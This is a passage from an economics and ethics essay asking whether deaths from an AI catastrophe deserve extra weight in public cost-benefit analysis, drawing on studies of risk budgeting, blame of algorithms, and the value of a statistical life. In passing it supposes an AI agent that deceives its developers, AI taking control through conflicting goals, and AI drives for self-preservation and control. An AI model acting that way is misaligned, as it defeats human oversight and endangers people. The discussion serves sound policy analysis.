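A fixed budget makes people give up protection from one danger to get more from another, so it might seem a better test. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. Participants saw the chance of each disaster and how much the money would reduce it, and tried to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

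The best answer is often surprising, because humanity has to survive every risk and the chances multiply. Suppose we have a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. We can raise the first chance to 9% or the second to 80%:

improving the first = 9% × 40% = 3.6%

improving the second = 4% × 80% = 3.2%

The first option is better, even though it adds only 5 percentage points and the second adds 40. When money reduces two risks equally well, more of it should go to the one we are less likely to survive.

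Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks with the worst odds of survival. In a simple model Elga and colleagues fitted to the choices, people gave the odds of survival only about a quarter of the weight the best answers required. They gave about four-fifths of the required weight to how much the money would help. Presenting the problem in other ways did not improve their decisions.

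The three risks had no names, so participants couldn't favour preventing a human-caused one. The results still matter for anyone who wants to use budget choices to test whether people care more about preventing human-caused dangers. People might give more to AI safety than to asteroid defence because they think AI is harder to survive, or give the same to both out of habit. Their choices could reveal a preference about causes only if they believed that both dangers were equally likely and that money would reduce them equally.

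### Less outrage when an algorithm does wrong

The strongest explanation for the premium is anger at a culprit, and people may be less angry when the culprit is a machine. In a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked people about companies that had discriminated against women in hiring. Some read that a person had made the decisions, and others that an algorithm had. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made them, even though the women lost the same opportunities. The researchers found the same pattern among technology workers.

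Participants thought the algorithm was less likely than a manager to be acting out of prejudice, which explained much of the difference in outrage. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, so the anger they would have felt towards a biased manager did not simply shift to the firm that chose the software.

If the same is true of deadly harm, an AI catastrophe that nobody intended might produce a smaller outrage effect than an equally deadly terrorist attack that used AI. People might even react to it more as they would to a natural disaster. But losing a job offer is very different from mass death, and a hiring algorithm only sorts applicants. An AI agent that deceives its developers and pursues a plan may seem to have motives. If so, Bigman and colleagues' explanation implies that people would be angrier with it.

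In a 2020 paper, *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cases in which a car with both a human and an automated driver had killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. People who hear that an AI system failed while a careless employee was supervising it might likewise focus on the employee and give too little attention to the system's faults.

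### Stricter demands on self-driving cars

Studies of self-driving cars seem to suggest the opposite, because people accept less risk from the machine than from a human driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some people judged self-driving cars and others judged cars with human drivers. The researchers compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups accepted, and estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

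Under the first standard, a country that tolerates 100 deaths from human drivers would tolerate only 20 to 25 from self-driving cars. If it refused to allow self-driving cars that would cause 50, 50 more people would die than necessary. This resembles choosing between preventing 10 terrorism deaths and 15 flood deaths, except that here machines are held to a stricter standard than people.

We can't treat the ratio as the weight people put on deaths, though. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan attributed much of the demand for safety to two biases, algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs better than a person) and most people's belief that they drive better than average. Suppose a woman believes she is half as likely as the average driver to cause a fatal crash. A self-driving car that is 20% safer than average would seem more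 dangerous to her than driving herself. She would want it to be at least twice as safe as the average driver, even if she had nothing against machines and thought all road deaths were equally bad.

The two kinds of study therefore measure different reactions. Bigman and colleagues asked people to judge a wrong that had already happened to someone else, and outrage at a wrong depends on whether the culprit seems to have had a bad motive. In the car studies, people said how much future risk they would accept, often to themselves, which depends partly on whether they trust the machine and how much control they give up. A passenger can demand a very safe car and, without contradicting herself, feel less anger at its software after a crash than she would at a drunk driver. Dread and a sense of betrayal could make her more cautious without making her hate anyone.

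Outrage and caution would predict different results for AI catastrophe. If outrage matters most, people should pay more to prevent terrorists from using AI to kill a million people than to prevent an AI system from killing a million by accident. If mistrust of machines matters most, they may pay at least as much to prevent the accident as the attack, and more to prevent either than to prevent a volcanic eruption with the same death toll. Paying more to prevent the accident than the eruption would look like a premium on preventing human-caused deaths, even if people blamed no one for the accident.

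## Should the premium apply to AI catastrophe risk?

Governments probably shouldn't give extra weight to deaths from an AI catastrophe just because humans would have caused it. If the risk is anywhere near what many AI researchers believe, the ordinary value of a statistical life (VSL) already justifies spending a great deal on prevention. If the risk is a tenth as large, doubling the value of each life often wouldn't change whether prevention is worth funding. A premium would matter mainly where AI safety is slightly less cost-effective than protection from a natural danger. It wouldn't favor AI safety over preventing nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because humans would cause those too.

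### What the ordinary value supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government fund a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect the package to reduce the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

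A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Among 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths. Preventing them is worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million per death, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test without any premium or any value placed on the lives of future generations.

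The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. Doubling the value of each life would lower that threshold to 0.031, so such a premium would change whether the package is worth its cost only if the true reduction lay between those two figures.

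AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package. Most of the money goes to pandemics, so the result for the whole package doesn't prove that the AI part is worth its cost. With the same values, though, $10 billion breaks even if it cuts the risk by only about 1 in 65,000.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend instead of testing a particular package. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of American output per person (about $85,000). She could spread the payment over the decade or two before the danger arrives. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

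In his model, the best level of spending satisfies:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones's deliberately low figures are 0.01, 1% and 180:

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

People should then spend about 1.8% as much on safety as on consumption. Jones's full calculation gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. He assumes that half the risk is avoidable, and that spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Nobody knows whether spending could reduce the risk that much. When Jones varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce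 it.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger numbers. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can remove an immediate 10% chance of extinction from advanced AI by giving up a fixed share of consumption every year, forever. The planner would give up about 70% or more, and 87.5% in the central case. But the central case also assumes that safe AI makes consumption grow by 30% a year, so people who gave up that much would be back at today's level of consumption in seven or eight years.

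### Why the value of a statistical life doesn't scale up

Valuing 340 million American lives at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, which is almost 120 years of the country's output and more than anyone could pay. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, warn that the value of a statistical life, applied to a whole population, can easily exceed the country's total output over the next 40 years.

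The $10 million figure applies only to small changes in risk. Martin and Pindyck cite an estimate by Hugonnier and colleagues in which the VSL is $8.4 million but people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

The calculation can still work for a catastrophe that would kill everyone, as long as the change in each person's risk is small. Suppose a programme cuts the risk of everyone in a country of 340 million dying by 0.1 percentage points:

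340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000 expected deaths prevented

340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

That comes to $10,000 per person, or $40,000 for a family of four. Most families would struggle to pay this at once but could manage it over several years. A 1-point cut would come to $100,000 per person, and a 10-point cut to $1 million. By then, the multiplied figure is clearly no longer a realistic estimate of what people would pay.

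Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by asking how large a fall in everyone's consumption would be as bad as a catastrophe that kills some share of the population. If a life is worth seven times lifetime consumption, and people are moderately averse to risk, then:

equivalent fall = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 7 × share killed)

A catastrophe that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in consumption, and one that kills 10% is as bad as a 41% fall.

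A premium that doubles the value of each life raises the 7 to 14. The equivalent fall then grows from 26% to 41% for the smaller catastrophe, but only from 88% to 93% for one that kills everyone. People can't give up more than everything they have, so a multiplier measured on ordinary hazards has less and less effect on payments as the stakes rise. Martin and Pindyck built the model for pandemics, in which each person's chance of dying stays low, so the figures for extinction are only illustrative. Growiec and Prettner's model gives a similar result. If extinction counted as twice as great a loss, their planner's payment would rise from 87.5% to about 98%.

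The ordinary value of preventing a death may also be too low for extinction. Someone who dies in a car crash can leave her savings to her children, but extinction would leave no heirs and kill everyone she loves. Wage studies of dangerous jobs can't measure that additional loss. But an asteroid would cause the same loss as an AI system, so this is a reason to value preventing extinction more highly whatever the cause.

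### Paying to prevent several catastrophes

A country that spends a large share of its income on AI safety has less left for other dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) illustrates this with two catastrophes, each of which will halve consumption at a known date unless people prevent it. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35%, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, yet people do best by choosing only one. Once they have paid for the first, preventing the second is worth 33% of their consumption but still costs 35%.

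Martin and Pindyck applied the idea to seven threats, using what they call rough numbers: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. AI wasn't on the list. A threat belongs in the best set to prevent only if:

its benefit ÷ (1 + benefits of preventing the others in the set) > its cost

A moderately risk-averse society should prevent all of these catastrophes except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. The benefit of preventing a climate catastrophe is 0.034, narrowly below the cost of 0.042.

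Suppose we apply a premium to their figures by doubling the benefits of preventing the three clearly human-caused threats (climate change and the two kinds of terrorism). Climate's score rises to 0.063, so it joins the set, and nothing drops out. With higher risk aversion, floods originally made the set and bioterrorism didn't, but doubling leaves them almost tied for last place. A premium can therefore take money away from protection against natural disasters even when that protection is worth more than it costs.

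### Twice the value or ten times the risk

Suppose a programme would remove a twentieth of the risk that AI kills everyone. For someone who puts that risk at 2%, the programme would cut it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $3.4 trillion to Americans. For someone who puts it at 0.2%, the cut would be 0.01 points, worth $340 billion. If the second person applies a premium that doubles the value of each life, the benefit rises to $680 billion, still only a fifth of the first person's figure without a premium.

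Disagreements this large are normal. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that estimates from superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events, and experts in the field differ about tenfold. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites experts whose estimates range from effectively zero to 99%. Language models' estimates vary less, with a median of 10% and most between 3.5% and 15.8%, but the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement adds little evidence.

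Experts and superforecasters seem to disagree less about whether AI will do serious harm than about whether it could end humanity. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

The chance of an AI catastrophe can't be used as an estimate of the chance of human extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the panel estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so treating that 10% as the chance of everyone dying would vastly overstate the expected deaths.

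Jones's model gives a fuller comparison because the risk and the value of life are always multiplied together in his equation, so doubling either has the same effect. He gives the middle-column figures for risks up to 2%, and the rest follow from his equation.

| Chance of extinction without spending | Best share of GDP, ordinary value | Best share of GDP, doubled value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
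| 0.5% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| 2% | 23.2% | about 30% |
| 10% | about 40% | about 46% |

At a risk of 0.1%, the model's optimal spending is zero with or without the premium, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending. At 10%, doubling the value of preventing these deaths adds only about 6 percentage points of GDP to an already very large budget. The premium has its largest effect at risks between these two, but even there, raising the estimated risk from 0.5% to 2% changes optimal spending more than the premium does.

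Technical assumptions can matter even more. Growiec and Prettner also calculated the highest immediate extinction risk that a planner would accept in return for 30% growth. The answer was about 0.28% with a realistic aversion to risk, but 45% with a somewhat lower aversion, under which extra wealth loses its value more slowly. No plausible premium could offset an error in that assumption.

### Companies that gamble with other people's lives

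The best argument for applying the premium to AI is that identifiable companies are creating the risk by building the technology for gain, and some of their leaders openly say it could be disastrous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Most of the people who would die have no say in whether the companies go ahead. The 272 experts judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks, and placed most of the responsibility for addressing those risks on developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

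An asteroid wrongs nobody, but a company that knowingly gambles with strangers' lives arguably wrongs them even if nobody is harmed, and a government that encourages the gamble may share the blame. Pogge holds that societies have a special responsibility for harms their own rules produce. If so, such a government would have more reason to prevent an AI catastrophe than an asteroid strike.

But this is mainly an argument for making the companies stop or pay. Suppose a new model raises the risk of everyone dying by 0.01 percentage points. At the ordinary value of a life, its developer has imposed an expected loss of $340 billion on Americans alone. Jones suggests that governments might tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Unlike a premium in a public budget, a tax or a binding safety rule could change what developers do.

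Shulman and Thornley add a reason for rules that bind every developer. Companies and countries racing to build powerful AI may cut corners, and those that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. This is a strong case for regulation even if every death counts equally.

A premium could also distort decisions about how fast to develop AI. Suppose a one-year delay would prevent 100,000 expected deaths from an AI catastrophe but hold back treatments that would have saved 150,000 people from natural diseases. If every death counts equally, the delay leads to 50,000 more expected deaths than it prevents. If AI deaths count double, the delay looks worthwhile. Someone might reply that patients have no claim to a cure that others can develop only by endangering everyone, much as the five patients have no claim to the murdered man's organs. But that would be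 a moral limit on what developers may do, and counting AI deaths double is a poor way to express such a limit.

### What the weight would measure

Nobody has established a premium for deaths from AI. An analyst would have to borrow one from surveys about other hazards, where the effect is often small and hard to separate from beliefs about the risk. The standard American value of a statistical life is based mostly on the risk of accidents at work, which are usually human-caused, so it may already include a premium for human-caused deaths. If it does, a consistent analyst would use the standard value for AI deaths and a lower one for natural deaths.

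Applying a premium measured on small accidents to an AI catastrophe is even less reliable because the catastrophe would be so much larger. If anger at a culprit adds a roughly fixed sum to what people will pay to prevent deaths, the percentage premium could be almost zero for a disaster that kills millions.

"AI catastrophe" also covers events that differ morally. Terrorists might use an AI system to design a virus, a developer might skip a safety test, or a system might pursue aims nobody intended even though its developers took reasonable care. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could take control without being hostile or conscious, just because its goals conflict with ours. Among the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, while 51% agreed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.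 Experts who disagree about this will also disagree about whom to blame.

Suppose an analyst gives deaths from misuse a weight of 2, deaths from negligence 1.5 and deaths that nobody could reasonably have prevented 1. She thinks misuse accounts for 20% of expected deaths, negligence for 30% and a system's own conduct for 50%. If she treats the system's conduct as nobody's fault, the average weight is:

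(0.2 × 2) + (0.3 × 1.5) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.35

If she decides that releasing such a system is always negligent, the average rises to 1.6. All these numbers are invented, but any single premium for AI would depend on an unstated choice like this one.

Some of the better reasons for spending more on human-caused harms also weaken at the scale of extinction. Preventing a terrorist attack prevents the fear it would cause among survivors, but extinction would leave no survivors. And if people give extinction extra weight because it would end humanity's future, an analyst who adds a separate value for future generations counts that future twice.

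Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value of a statistical life for some catastrophes, including nuclear winter and engineered pandemics. They draw an analogy with official advice to put a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because cancer deaths tend to be more unpleasant. But a natural virus could kill just as painfully, so this higher value isn't a premium for human causes.

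### Which priorities would change

A premium of two can move AI safety above a natural hazard in priority only if spending on the natural hazard saves between one and two times as many lives for the same money. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Danger | Expected deaths prevented per $1 billion | Weighted total with premium | Rank without premium | Rank with premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
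| Engineered pandemics | 160 | 320 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaria | 150 | 150 | 2 | 4 |
| Natural pandemics | 130 | 130 | 3 | 5 |
| Nuclear war | 120 | 240 | 4 | 2 |
| Asteroids | 110 | 110 | 5 | 6 |
| AI catastrophe | 100 | 200 | 6 | 3 |

AI safety moves from last place to third, passing malaria, natural pandemics and asteroids. It stays behind nuclear war and engineered pandemics because their totals double too. A government that moved $1 billion from malaria to AI safety because of the new ranking would expect 50 more people to die.

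The cost of saving a life often differs between causes by much more than a factor of two. If malaria prevention saved ten times as many lives per dollar as AI safety, doubling the weight on AI deaths would leave malaria far ahead. AI could also rank first without a premium. Growiec and Prettner note that humanity would probably last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, which implies an extinction risk of roughly 0.03% a century. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, which is about 300 times as high, though it includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Even if Ord's figure is ten times too large, AI is a much bigger threat than all natural causes of extinction together. Asteroid defence could still be the better purchase if it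 is cheap and reliable enough.

The premium could move AI risk above nuclear war or engineered pandemics only if deaths caused by AI received more weight than deaths from those threats, which would be hard to justify. If deliberate killing deserves the most weight, deaths from nuclear attacks and bioterrorism should count at least as much as deaths from AI misuse, and more than deaths from an AI accident. A premium that varied with wrongdoing might therefore lower the relative priority of AI safety.

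Pandemics are also hard to fit into such a ranking. Better masks, vaccines and wastewater monitoring protect people from a virus whether it came from a bat or a laboratory. If deaths from engineered viruses count double and make up half the deaths a vaccine programme is expected to prevent, the programme's average weight is 1.5, and that weight would change with every new estimate of how the next pandemic is likely to start.

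Some disasters would be both AI catastrophes and engineered pandemics. Jones describes a data centre full of AI systems as capable as leading biochemists, which could help someone invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. An analyst who counts those deaths in both categories will overstate the total risk. She also can't use the premium to choose between funding AI security and funding vaccines, since the deaths have the same human cause either way. She has to estimate which would prevent more deaths, and the vaccines might also save people from a natural outbreak.
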